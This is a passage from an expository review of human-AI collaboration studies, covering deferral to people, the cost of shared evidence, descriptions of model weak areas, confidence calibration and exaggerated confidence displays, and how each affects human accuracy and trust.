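The rule also treats all images with the same score alike. It can find a range of scores in which people did better on average, but within that range it can't separate images that are hard only for the classifier from those that are hard for everyone.

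### Four messages about deferred images

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and showed each 80 deferred images, 20 in each of four conditions: no information about the classifier, a note that it had deferred, its prediction, or both the note and the prediction. The researchers varied which images appeared in which condition. They chose images so that half contained animals and the classifier was right on half.

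Participants first learned how the system worked and practised with its help on ten images, nine of which it got right. They then rated each image on a scale from "definitely no animal" to "definitely animal".

| Message | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Deferral only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | about 56.5% |
| Deferral and prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the averages Bondi and colleagues report for images with and without each kind of information. The benefit of knowing about the deferral and the harm from seeing the prediction were statistically significant. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti images also did better when they knew the classifier had deferred. But Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern with every dataset or type of user.

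### Why seeing the prediction did harm

On these images, the classifier's predictions were no better than guessing, since they were right half the time on a question with two possible answers, but people still followed them. When the classifier was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 50.6% with no message to 41.9% with the prediction alone. When it was right, their accuracy rose by only 5.1 points.

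The loss was bigger than the gain because more people could be misled than corrected. With no message, about a third of answers disagreed with the classifier when it was right, and about half when it was wrong. Seeing the prediction turned about one in six of those disagreements into agreement in both cases, so participants showed no sign of telling good predictions from bad ones. The prediction raised agreement with the classifier by 11.6 points when people had little confidence in their own answer, but by only 4.5 points when they had more.

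When people saw the deferral message along with the prediction, their accuracy on images the classifier got wrong returned to about 50%. They apparently discounted the prediction once they knew the classifier had deferred, but their overall accuracy was still about three points lower than with the deferral message alone.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their safety tasks. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, the panels' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they chose from up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. On one lie-detection dataset, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right one was on the list, raters picked the right one from the list only 11% of the time. They saw the answers in random order, so they weren't simply taking the first.

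Seeing the machine's answer would have helped with photographs as clear as HRL's, so a machine need not always hide it. A doubtful prediction is most harmful when people can't check it themselves, as with a distant shape that may or may not be an antelope.

### Why the deferral message may have helped

Bondi and colleagues guess that people took the message to mean the image was difficult and so concentrated harder. That is plausible, because some of the animals were tiny figures on the horizon and a second look could help. But they report no response times, which would be the simplest way to check this, and they recommend that future studies collect them.

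Some of the 3.5-point difference may be accuracy that participants lost when they saw no message. They knew that the system sometimes deferred, but not that it had deferred on all 80 images, so without a message they could have assumed that the classifier had high confidence and looked less carefully. The message might add little for someone whose job consisted only of deferred images, because they would already know that each one was difficult.

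People may also have become more likely to report an animal because they assumed something in the image had confused the classifier. This would raise accuracy on images with animals and lower it on empty ones. Separate accuracy figures for the two types would show whether this happened, but Bondi and colleagues give only the combined figure.

The message doesn't seem to have helped on the images the classifier got wrong, where people were most needed. Participants were at about chance on these images in every condition except prediction only, where they did worse. Most of the gain therefore probably came from images the classifier got right.

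In medicine, deferral had a harmful side effect. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians' decisions when an AI withheld its prediction with their decisions when they had no AI. Deferral undid part of the harm that inaccurate AI did to treatment decisions, but clinicians missed more conditions than they did without AI, and so undertreated patients, even though they had to confirm beforehand that the AI was expressing no opinion on the deferred conditions. Some may have taken deferrals as reassurance, whereas Bondi's participants seem to have taken them as warnings.

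### The size of the gain

The deferral message raised accuracy by 3.5 points on the 1% of images that the system deferred. If the effect carried over to normal use, it would raise team accuracy by about 0.035 points, or about 35 more correct labels a month among 109,000 images. Perfect allocation would add 2.2 points to the classifier's accuracy, more than 60 times as much. If the system deferred 20% of images, the same 3.5-point benefit on deferred images would raise team accuracy by 0.7 points.

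Bondi and colleagues measured how often people followed the predictions, which is a form of reliance, but they report no trust ratings. Their experiment slightly supports HRL's claim about team performance, but it doesn't test the claim that people trust a classifier more when it reports uncertainty.

### When people and machines make the same errors

Leaving aside the effect of the message, handing the wildlife images to people achieved little. People who didn't see the classifier's prediction were right on 66.3% of the images it got right, but on only 50.5% of those it got wrong.

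In normal use, the classifier would be right on about 58 of every 100 deferred images. If people performed like the participants, they would correct about 21 of its 42 errors and replace about 19 of its 58 right answers with wrong ones. The net gain would be about two images per 100 deferred, or 0.02 percentage points of team accuracy at a 1% deferral rate. If people were as accurate on deferred images as the volunteers were overall, the gain would be 0.38 points. The participants were new to the task, so experienced volunteers might do better.

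Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive conditions under which a human-machine team outperforms both of its members. These conditions depend on how well each member corrects the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they also found a "dominance trap", in which an algorithm that is much more accurate than the clinicians can discourage them from correcting it.

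Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, offer a way to calculate how much overlap costs. In their model, a person and an AI each hold some pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Each side's capability τ grows with the amount of evidence it holds, and its accuracy alone is Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two are equally capable and the person weighs everything correctly, the formula for the team reduces to

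team accuracy = Φ(√(τ/(1 + λ)))

For a person and an AI who are each right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Evidence in common | Best possible team accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.3% |
| Half | 83.4% |
| Nine-tenths | 80.6% |
| All | 80.0% |

Kong and colleagues don't model deferral, but a deferral rule is one way of combining the person's and the model's judgments. Under their assumptions, it therefore can't beat these figures, however well the model chooses when to defer. When the person and the model see the same blurred shape and know the same things about antelopes, the person will mostly give the same answer as the model.

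The model also shows how a second opinion can make someone less accurate. A person who fully trusts the AI and treats its evidence as independent counts the shared evidence twice. With an overlap of nine-tenths, an AI that is right 70% of the time would lower that person's accuracy from 80% to about 79%. Even someone who allowed for the overlap perfectly would gain less than a tenth of a percentage point. Kong and colleagues therefore recommend withholding the AI's answer when the AI is weak and the overlap is high. Bondi's results fit that advice, since the classifier performed worst on the images it deferred.

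Overlap can be low, though. Kong and colleagues estimated it at about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning, using an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions with a language model's help. Shi and colleagues found that human and model errors were less correlated (0.41) than the errors of two models, Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60), so a person was a more useful second opinion than another AI on those tasks.

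### Deferring images that people find easier

A deferral rule can account for what people are good at. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, used photographs in 16 categories, such as bears and boats, with visual noise that made them harder to recognise. One network classified the photographs, and a second, trained on past human answers, predicted whether a person would classify each one correctly. The system deferred when the second network's confidence that the person would be right was higher than the first network's confidence in its own label.

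In the experiment, 196 people each labelled 20 photographs. One group got photographs that they knew the model had deferred, another got deferred photographs without knowing, and a third got a random selection. People were right on 67.1% of the random photographs and about 84% of the deferred ones. The deferred photographs were easier than average for people, although the model was right on only 60% of them.

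| | Wildlife images | Noisy photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Share deferred | 1% | about 17% |
| Machine accuracy on deferred images | 57.7% | 60% |
| Human accuracy on deferred images | about 60% | 84.5% |
| Team's gain over the machine alone | about 0.02 points | 4.2 points |

The 17% is inferred from the reported accuracies, and the human accuracy for wildlife images assumes the mix of right and wrong labels found in normal use. Both machines were right on a little more than half of the images they deferred. The gain was larger with the noisy photographs because the machine deferred more images and chose ones that people could label. HRL's photographs and the Air Force's cats and dogs were also easy for people to label.

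Knowing about the deferral made no significant difference to accuracy in Hemmer's experiment, which was 84.5% among people who knew and 83.7% among those who didn't. This doesn't contradict Bondi's result. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference is about four points, so Hemmer and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of 3.5 points. They did not measure trust in the model either. People given deferred photographs felt more capable and more satisfied with the task, whether or not they knew about the deferral.

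Whether the AI or the person delegates may also matter. In image-classification experiments that Fügener, Grahl and colleagues report in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, combined performance improved when the AI delegated to people but not when people delegated to the AI.

Developers can go further and train the classifier itself around people's strengths. In 2020, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained a classifier and its deferral rule together. For each training case, the rule outputs a number q between 0 and 1, the weight it gives to asking a person. One version of their method minimises

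loss(correct answer, q × human answer + (1 − q) × machine answer) + c × q

where c is the cost of asking. When q is close to 1, the machine's own answer barely affects the loss, so training concentrates on cases that the machine will have to handle alone.

One of their tests used 127 images of lymph-node tissue that pathologists had checked for cancer under time pressure. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing just 10% of the images. In a version of the method that estimates the value of asking, joint training cut the machine's error rate in that group from 29% to zero. The machine made more errors on another group, where the pathologists were almost never wrong, and the total loss fell by 2%. This shows the intended division of labour, but the first group contained only about 13 images, so the machine made only about four fewer errors there. On a larger set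 of galaxy images, joint training reduced the loss by 10–15% with a two-layer network and by more with a simpler one.

Wilder and colleagues calculated these gains from answers people had given without knowing that a machine might be choosing their cases. Their method assumes that people would answer the same way in a real team. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy can depend on which cases the machine sends. Deferral algorithms tend to hand over cases from categories that were rare in training. In a set of chest X-rays where about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung, three algorithms with a target deferral rate of 10% deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung cases.

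To see how an uneven mix of images affects people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 participants to classify 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Accuracy was 75% when the two types were equally common, but 65–66% when one type made up 90% of the images. People did worse on whichever type was more common. They correctly classified 62% of smooth galaxies when most images were smooth, and 79% when few were.

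Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people start to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row, as students do when they keep answering "B" on a multiple-choice test. In the lopsided sets, participants who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong, although this analysis was exploratory. Bondi's participants had less reason to doubt themselves this way because their images were evenly split between animals and empty scenes. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that deferred cases may come mostly from one category, but have not yet tested whether the warning helps.

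## Describing where a model fails, in income prediction and skin-lesion diagnosis

A deferral message concerns a single image. Developers can instead describe the kinds of case in which a model tends to fail and let people decide how to handle them. Two studies tested this approach with models that did not defer, one predicting incomes and the other detecting skin cancer. In the first, some participants saw the model's accuracy on similar people beside each prediction. In the second, some participants got a general warning before they started.

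### A decision tree trained on a model's mistakes

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, used US census data on 196,665 Californians. Their AI was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. It used details such as age, education, type of employer and weekly working hours to predict whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. Its predictions were correct for 80% of the people who were not in its training data.

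To find out where it failed, the researchers trained one more tree:

1. They marked each of the forest's predictions on its own training data as right or wrong.
2. About 90% were right, so they balanced the data to contain equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. Otherwise a tree could have scored 90% by always answering "right".
3. They trained a single decision tree to tell the two apart from the same personal details. Each branch of the tree splits people by one detail, and after at most ten splits everyone ends up in a group, called a leaf.
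4. For each leaf, they calculated the share of people the forest had predicted correctly. The screen displayed this share as the AI's accuracy for similar individuals.

The instructions gave the example of a 58-year-old divorced local government employee with a high-school diploma who worked 53 hours a week. The AI predicted an income below $80,000, and the screen showed the AI's accuracy as 80% overall and 82.5% for similar people.

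Like HRL's confidence network, the tree learns from labels that record only whether each prediction was right. Its advantage is that a person can read the path to a leaf and see which details go with errors. But participants never saw the path, because Behzad and colleagues thought that even a single path through the 517-node tree might overwhelm people. Participants instead saw a number that looked much like a confidence score, so the experiment did not test whether explaining the AI's weaknesses would help.

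The tree was also rather poor at predicting when the forest would be wrong. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing on balanced data. If it recognised 66% of errors and 66% of correct predictions, then for every 100 people it would flag about 13 of the forest's 20 errors and 27 of its 80 correct predictions, so about two in three flagged predictions would actually be correct. The tree was also trained on errors the forest made on the training data, which may differ from the errors it makes on new people.

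### Scores with each kind of information

Behzad and colleagues recruited 272 people online and divided them into five groups. Everyone practised on ten cases and then judged 40 more for a bonus, learning after each decision whether they had been right. The AI was wrong on two of the practice cases and eight of the 40.

| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
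| Prediction, after learning that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

The last two groups scored significantly higher than the group without AI. The one-point difference between them is well within what chance would produce.

The group without AI is a poor baseline for judging the effect of communication, because it lacked the predictions as well as the information about them. The researchers also collected its data separately instead of assigning people to it at random. The confidence group scored 3.5 points higher than people who saw only the prediction, and the similar-individuals group scored 2.5 points higher. Judging by the reported standard errors, the first difference is borderline significant and the second is not significant.

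Anyone who accepted every prediction would have scored 80%. People who saw the model's accuracy for similar individuals scored 1.5 percentage points higher, a difference of less than one case in 40.

### Errors that looked reliable

The researchers chose eight AI errors for the experiment. In four of them, the confidence score and the accuracy for similar individuals were both below 80%, giving good reason for caution. In the other four, both were above 80%, which made the wrong prediction look safe.

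Behzad and colleagues report how each kind of information changed the odds that people followed the AI. The table converts their results into approximate percentages for a roughly average participant, aged 37, who got 7.7 of the ten practice cases right. The first two groups did not see a figure for each case, so their "high" and "low" refer to the figures the other groups saw.

| AI's prediction | Prediction only | Told "80% accurate" | Confidence score | Accuracy for similar individuals |
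|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (32 cases) | 93% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Wrong, high figure (4 cases) | 84% | 88% | 94% | 91% |
| Wrong, low figure (4 cases) | 62% | 70% | 50% | 48% |

These estimates match the first three groups' average scores to within about half a point. For the last group they give 83% instead of the reported 81.5%, so the estimates in that column are less certain.

A low figure made people more sceptical, though about half still accepted the wrong prediction. A high figure made them less sceptical. Showing confidence scores nearly tripled the odds that people would accept a misleading error, and showing the accuracy for similar individuals nearly doubled those odds. Across all eight errors, the effects of low and high figures roughly cancelled out, and over-reliance did not change significantly.

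The higher scores came from overruling fewer correct predictions. People who saw only the prediction overruled a correct one about 2.3 times, compared with about 1.2 times in the confidence group and 1.1 in the similar-individuals group. Under-reliance therefore fell by about half, but over-reliance stayed much the same. HRL, by contrast, reported that both fell.

This outcome depends on the mix of errors. Over-reliance would presumably have fallen too if all eight errors had low confidence scores, and it would have risen if all eight had high ones. On these rough estimates, confidence scores reduce over-reliance only if they mark more than about two errors in five as doubtful. A developer who adds a confidence display without checking that proportion could make people accept more errors.

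Even without figures to guide them, people were worse at noticing the errors that the AI's self-assessment missed. In the prediction-only column, they accepted 84% of these misleading errors but only 62% of the others. This may be because, when a person's details look typical of a low earner, the forest and the participants are both likely to classify them as one. If so, self-assessment tends to fail on the cases where people are least likely to catch the mistake themselves, and a high figure then further reduces their doubt.

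The evidence for this is thin because only four cases represent each kind of error, and those cases may have been unusual in other ways. The reported standard errors are also about the size they would be if every decision were treated as independent. Some people follow an AI more readily than others, so one person's decisions tend to be alike and the real uncertainty is larger.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing people the model's accuracy for similar individuals calibrated their trust slightly better than showing them confidence scores. Their results don't establish this. People who saw the accuracy were a little less likely to follow wrong predictions, but the difference was not significant, and the confidence group had the higher average score.

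People also have trouble noticing when an AI's self-assessment is unreliable. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found that only 26% of people working with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Telling people about the problem and giving them feedback reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and did not improve the final answers.

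### Whether trust ratings changed

After the task, participants rated four statements from 0 to 100, including "I trusted the AI to provide useful suggestions" and "The AI knows its own limitations". Behzad and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups on any statement. Showing people where an AI is weak appeared to change neither their trust in it nor their sense of understanding it.

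But the study doesn't show that trust stayed the same. The researchers' regression allows the effect of each kind of information to vary with a participant's score, and it tests those effects for someone who scored zero, while participants averaged about 80%. At that average, the regression's estimate of trust is about 12 points higher with confidence scores than with the prediction alone, and about 18 points higher with the accuracy for similar individuals. A direct comparison of two groups would have had a standard error of about five points, so differences this large would probably have been significant.

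In the regression, trust was also about 14 points higher among people told only that the AI was 80% accurate, although they scored barely better than the prediction-only group. If these differences are real, any information about accuracy may have raised trust. Lai and Tan reported something similar in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), in which people tried to spot deceptive reviews. Any statement of the machine's accuracy raised trust in its predictions, even when the stated accuracy was 50%. The effect of the 50% statement almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency.

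### A warning before the first skin lesion

The skin-cancer study, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), described the model's limits once, at the start. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and plans. Their 418 participants, from a broadly representative UK sample, each judged an AI's predictions for 15 skin lesions.

Each case had a photograph of the lesion and a melanoma score from 0 to 100. A reliability score, also from 0 to 100, indicated how similar the image was to the model's training data. A map showed which parts of the image had most influenced the prediction. Participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it seemed, and estimated its accuracy.

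Participants did not diagnose the lesions or choose whether to accept the predictions. The study therefore did not measure reliance or team accuracy, and can't show whether disclosing limits led to better decisions. They also did not learn which predictions were wrong.

Everyone learned the system's overall accuracy beforehand. The five groups differed in what else they saw:

| Shown before the 15 cases | Average trust in the predictions |
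|---|---|
| No examples | 66.8 |
| Two predictions made with high confidence | 69.8 |
| Two predictions made with low confidence | 71.3 |
| One of each | 71.2 |
| One of each, and a warning about distorted images | 73.1 |

The warning was that rotating or blurring an image, or changing its brightness, could greatly alter the model's prediction and the other information on the screen, even though the lesion was the same. Only the last group saw the warning, along with an example.

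That group's trust was 6.3 points higher than that of people who saw no examples, and the difference remained significant after the researchers allowed for general trust in AI, knowledge and other characteristics. But the group had seen both examples and a warning, so the fairest test of the warning is a comparison with people who saw the same two types of example without it. The difference between those groups was 1.9 points, with a margin of error of about five points either way. The warning may have had no effect, and the examples may account for most of the increase.

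The group that got the warning also estimated the predictions' accuracy 5.9 points higher than the group with no examples did. On a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, the two groups no longer differed significantly once the researchers allowed for participants' other characteristics.

It would be odd if warning people that the model was fragile had helped to raise their trust in it. They do seem to have taken in the warning, since they scored 3.99 out of 5 on questions checking whether they had noticed it, compared with 3.40 in the other groups. They may have given the developers credit for candour. They may also have had little use for the information, because acting on it required them to recognise which of the 15 photographs were blurred or badly lit enough to cause errors, and the researchers had not selected the cases to test this. An experiment that mixed clear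 and distorted photographs could show whether the warning lowers trust specifically in the model's diagnoses of the distorted ones.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that disclosing the model's limits affected how well people calibrated their trust from case to case. They measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six benchmarks, such as the model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the cases each person saw. The group that got the warning differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six benchmarks.

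Higher trust can bring people closer to a benchmark without helping them tell right predictions from wrong ones, as with HRL's ratings. In every group, average trust did not differ significantly from the accuracy of the predictions people had seen, so there is little sign that the increase corrected trust that was too low.

People's ratings of their trust in a prediction correlated at 0.93 with how trustworthy they found it and at 0.87 with their estimate of its accuracy. This supports the criticism Ingram made of the Glasgow ratings, that people asked about trust may mostly be estimating reliability.

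### Being told about errors and seeing them

Ventura and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of five sets of 15 cases, with different mixes of right and wrong predictions, which let them compare the influence of the cases with that of the introduction. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in participants' average trust, and adding the introduction brought the total to 11.8%. By this measure, the two had about equal influence, and most of the variation came from other factors.

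For calibration, measured as the distance between trust and the benchmarks, the cases explained 30.6% of the variation on average, and the introduction explained another 3.2%. The researchers infer that participants noticed how good the predictions were. But most of the benchmarks themselves depend on the cases. If every participant had rated every prediction 70, those who saw less accurate predictions would still have ended up at a different distance from the benchmark. The 30.6% therefore exaggerates how much participants noticed, and the 6.4% is a better measure.

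Even that smaller influence may come from people reacting to the melanoma and reliability scores on the screen, which also varied between the sets, rather than from seeing errors. People without medical training usually can't tell that a melanoma prediction is wrong, and nobody told them. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, or roughly three points over the session, but this decline was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for differences between the groups. The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved with experience, as expected when people get no feedback.

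The income experiment did give feedback, so participants could learn from the AI's mistakes. By the end of the practice round, they had seen it get eight of ten predictions right. People who were told at the outset that it was 80% accurate scored only 0.6 points higher on average than people who had to work this out themselves.

The statement raised the odds that people followed the AI by about a third, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, though only the increase when it was right was significant. We would expect this from a figure that applies equally to every case.

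*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes earlier research in which the effect of stated accuracy on trust depended on the accuracy people observed. Accounts differ on how much confidence scores affect trust. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which stated and observed accuracy both influenced trust more than confidence scores did. Behzad and colleagues, citing what appears to be the same 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, say that confidence had a significant influence on trust.

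Neither the income study nor the skin-lesion study fully separates the effect of being told where the model fails from the effect of seeing it fail. Researchers could separate them by giving half the participants a description of the model's weak areas and telling a separately chosen half, after each case, whether the model was right. If the description helped only participants without this feedback, it would be a substitute for experience. If it also helped those with feedback, it would contain information they had not discovered for themselves.

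### General descriptions and signals about the case in hand

A person given a general warning has to remember it and recognise when it applies. A signal attached to each case removes that burden. The accuracy for similar individuals falls between the two, because the figure changes from case to case but describes a whole group. If the AI is right about 82.5% of the people in a leaf, you can't tell from the figure which people it is wrong about.

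Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, also attached descriptions of a group to the individual cases in it. Each of their 225 participants labelled 30 hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. Some had no AI, some saw a simulated AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and descriptions of the AI's weak areas. The AI was right on 95% of ordinary cases, but on only 40% of one difficult type and 20% of another. The descriptions appeared only on the difficult types and used wording such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

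People given the descriptions did better than those without AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate on their own. Overall accuracy was not significantly higher with the descriptions than with the AI's answers alone in any of the three tasks. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not differ significantly either, though with about 25 people per group, the study could have missed modest effects.

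People who saw only the AI's answers often confused two species of woodpecker when the AI did, and those who saw the description did significantly better. On hotel reviews, which participants had to classify as genuine or fake, the descriptions made no significant difference to accuracy on the difficult types of review. When an AI is right 20% of the time on a question with two possible answers, a person can be right 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite answer, but participants did not take advantage of this. They seem to have treated the description as a reason to judge for themselves, which helps only people who are good at the task.

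Some of the benefit came from cases without a description. In all three tasks, people with the descriptions were significantly more accurate on ordinary cases than people without AI, and Cabrera and colleagues think they relied on the AI more in those cases. If people are warned about a machine's known weak areas, the absence of a warning is also a signal, much like HRL's "I Do Not Need Assistance". As in the income study, that signal is harmful when the machine has weaknesses its developers have not found.

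*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared teaching people general rules about when to rely on an AI with advising them on each case. A program searched past decisions for groups of similar cases in which people had relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model wrote a rule describing each group. Some participants learned these rules from examples before starting. Others got a recommendation with each case to use or ignore the AI, and a third group got both. The two tasks were spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

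| Team accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI without a person | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person and AI, no teaching or advice | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Teaching beforehand | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Advice with each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Teaching people about traffic lights was the only approach that significantly improved on unaided teamwork. This doesn't show that teaching is better than case-by-case advice, because the 1.2-point difference between them is smaller than its margin of error. But people spent only about six seconds on each photograph after the lesson, compared with nearly nine when they had to read a recommendation. They could also see the AI's confidence score for every photograph, so the lesson gave them something the score alone had not.

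Neither approach helped on exam questions. Accuracy was about five points lower with advice alone, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, which could already have warned people. The AI was also about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so ignoring it was often a mistake.

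Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed for language models. They judge whether a weak area is worth teaching by two measures:

- coverage = errors in the area ÷ all the model's errors
- error ratio = errors in the area ÷ right answers in the area

They set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, so the model gets at least a third of the cases wrong. At that minimum, someone who stops using the model for the whole area loses two right answers for every error avoided.

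Coverage can be just as limiting. On school mathematics problems, only one topic met the threshold for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it contained 11.2% of the model's errors, so someone who learned that lesson perfectly would have had no warning of the rest. With GPT-3.5, every mathematics subject in the exam questions met the threshold, so the lesson would have been not to trust the model with mathematics at all. The automatic methods that Stringham and colleagues tested, including the one Mozannar's team had used, also had mixed success in finding known weak areas.

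A signal about each case can in principle cover all of a model's errors, including those that fit no pattern a person could learn. But the signal has to separate right answers from wrong ones, as Li and Steyvers showed with their coloured dots, and people have to act on it, which they don't always do. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual puzzles were right 24.6% of the time alone and 53.5–60.5% of the time with an AI's answers. Adding predicted probabilities or explanations to the answers produced no significant further gain.

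Both approaches also depend on whether people can find a better answer once they know the machine may be wrong. In a user study by Stringham and colleagues, lessons about a language model's weak areas helped people predict when it would fail, but earlier lessons of this kind had not raised team accuracy on the same task.

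## Whether accurate confidence scores change what people decide

A confidence score can mislead people if it doesn't match how often the machine is right, or if they read an accurate 90% as something less. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* tested a correction for each problem. Calibrating the scores had almost no effect on what people decided, but distorting them to suit human perception did. Other researchers have found that simply exaggerating the scores can make a team more accurate.

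### Rain forecasts and loan approvals

The researchers trained one neural network to predict rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay a loan. Both were right about 80% of the time. The researchers then calibrated both networks with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the frequency at which similar past predictions came true. For example, if it rained on 70% of the days the network scored at 90%, the new score is 70%. The method never reverses the order of two scores. Calibration cut the average gap between score and frequency from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans, while accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points.

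The further correction comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The standard formula for the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ = 1 means no distortion and smaller values mean more. The researchers used 0.71, an estimate for people in the US. For a displayed 90%, p^γ is 0.928 and (1 − p)^γ is 0.195. Their sum raised to the power 1/0.71 is 1.177, and 0.928 ÷ 1.177 is 0.79. A displayed 90% therefore feels like about 79%.

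| Displayed probability | Perceived probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 79% |

The correction uses this table in reverse. To make people perceive a 79% chance of rain, the screen has to display about 90%, and to make them perceive 17%, it has to display 10%. (The study's approximate formula gives 93% to 94% in the first case, which is too high.) The corrected scores are no longer calibrated, because it rains on fewer than 90% of the days marked "90%".

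The rain experiment had 150 online participants and the loan experiment had 175. Each person saw 20 cases with one of five kinds of score: raw, calibrated, raw then corrected, calibrated then corrected, or a control with random outcomes. In the rain task, people saw only the forecast and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, they read about the borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, then saw the network's estimate and could revise their rating. After each case, they learned the outcome and rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

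Trust was lowest in the random control and did not differ significantly among the other four versions. But with 30 or 35 people per version, the experiments could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of around 0.7 standard deviations.

The researchers also measured the correlation between each person's ratings and the scores. It was no higher for calibrated scores than for raw ones. It was highest when the scores were both calibrated and corrected for perception, and significantly higher than for every other version, except in the loan task, where the difference from raw scores with the same correction was not significant.

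Calibration alone had little effect, probably because isotonic regression barely changes how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The US Air Force's "calibrated" models, by contrast, changed which answers got low confidence scores, and people came to trust those models more over time.

A higher correlation also doesn't mean better decisions. In the loan task, people gained 10 cents for a rating of 5 if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents if not, and a rating of 4 halved both amounts. The best choice was therefore 5 at any chance of repayment above 50%. Someone who followed the percentages closely would have earned less than someone who always chose 1 or 5. The researchers report the average bonus for the whole experiment, 31 cents, but not whether any version of the scores led to better loan decisions.

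### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) did measure decision quality, and they distorted the scores much more openly. Participants answered two-choice questions about which period a painting came from, which US city a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and how much a person earned. They answered on a sliding scale, saw advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their answer. The advice was presented as about 80% accurate. It was actually the average of earlier participants' answers, which made it roughly calibrated.

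People used this advice too little. In the first round of data, they were right 64–73% of the time before seeing it, depending on the task, and 74–77% afterwards. They would have done better by accepting all of it.

Vodrahalli and colleagues explain this with a model in two stages. In the first, called activation, the person either changes their answer or ignores the advice. In the second, called integration, a person who does respond decides how far to move. Participants responded to the advice on 35–56% of questions, depending on the task. The researchers trained one small network to predict each stage and then searched for the distortion that would produce the most accurate final answers. If the advice has confidence p, its log-odds are L = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the display uses

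displayed log-odds = αL + β

Here α stretches the scores and β sets a minimum. With α = 1 and β = 1, a score of 60% appears as 80%, and no score appears below 73%. The recommended answer never changes. The best β was large, which suggests that low-confidence advice does little good because people don't respond to it.

The researchers then recruited 50 new people in the US for each task and showed each person either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Final accuracy was higher with the exaggerated confidence on nearly all the tasks. In a further test on paintings and cities with 100 people in the UK, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with exaggeration (8.5 for paintings and 1.7 for cities). The improvement was significant when they combined the data from the two countries (p = 0.009).

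A more confident display can improve a team's accuracy when the AI is right more often than the person. Suppose they disagree on 100 two-choice questions and the AI is right on 70. If the display persuades the person to switch on 20 more of them, chosen roughly at random, about 14 switches will correct an error and six will create one, for a net gain of about eight right answers. Under-reliance falls but over-reliance rises, whereas HRL reported that better self-assessment reduced both.

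The gain from exaggerating an AI's confidence depends on the AI being clearly better than the person. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations, exaggeration added 0.7 points when the advice was 75% accurate and 3.1 points when it was 85% accurate. In their experiments with people, the biggest gain came on the paintings task, where the advice was right 90% of the time and people were weakest on their own.

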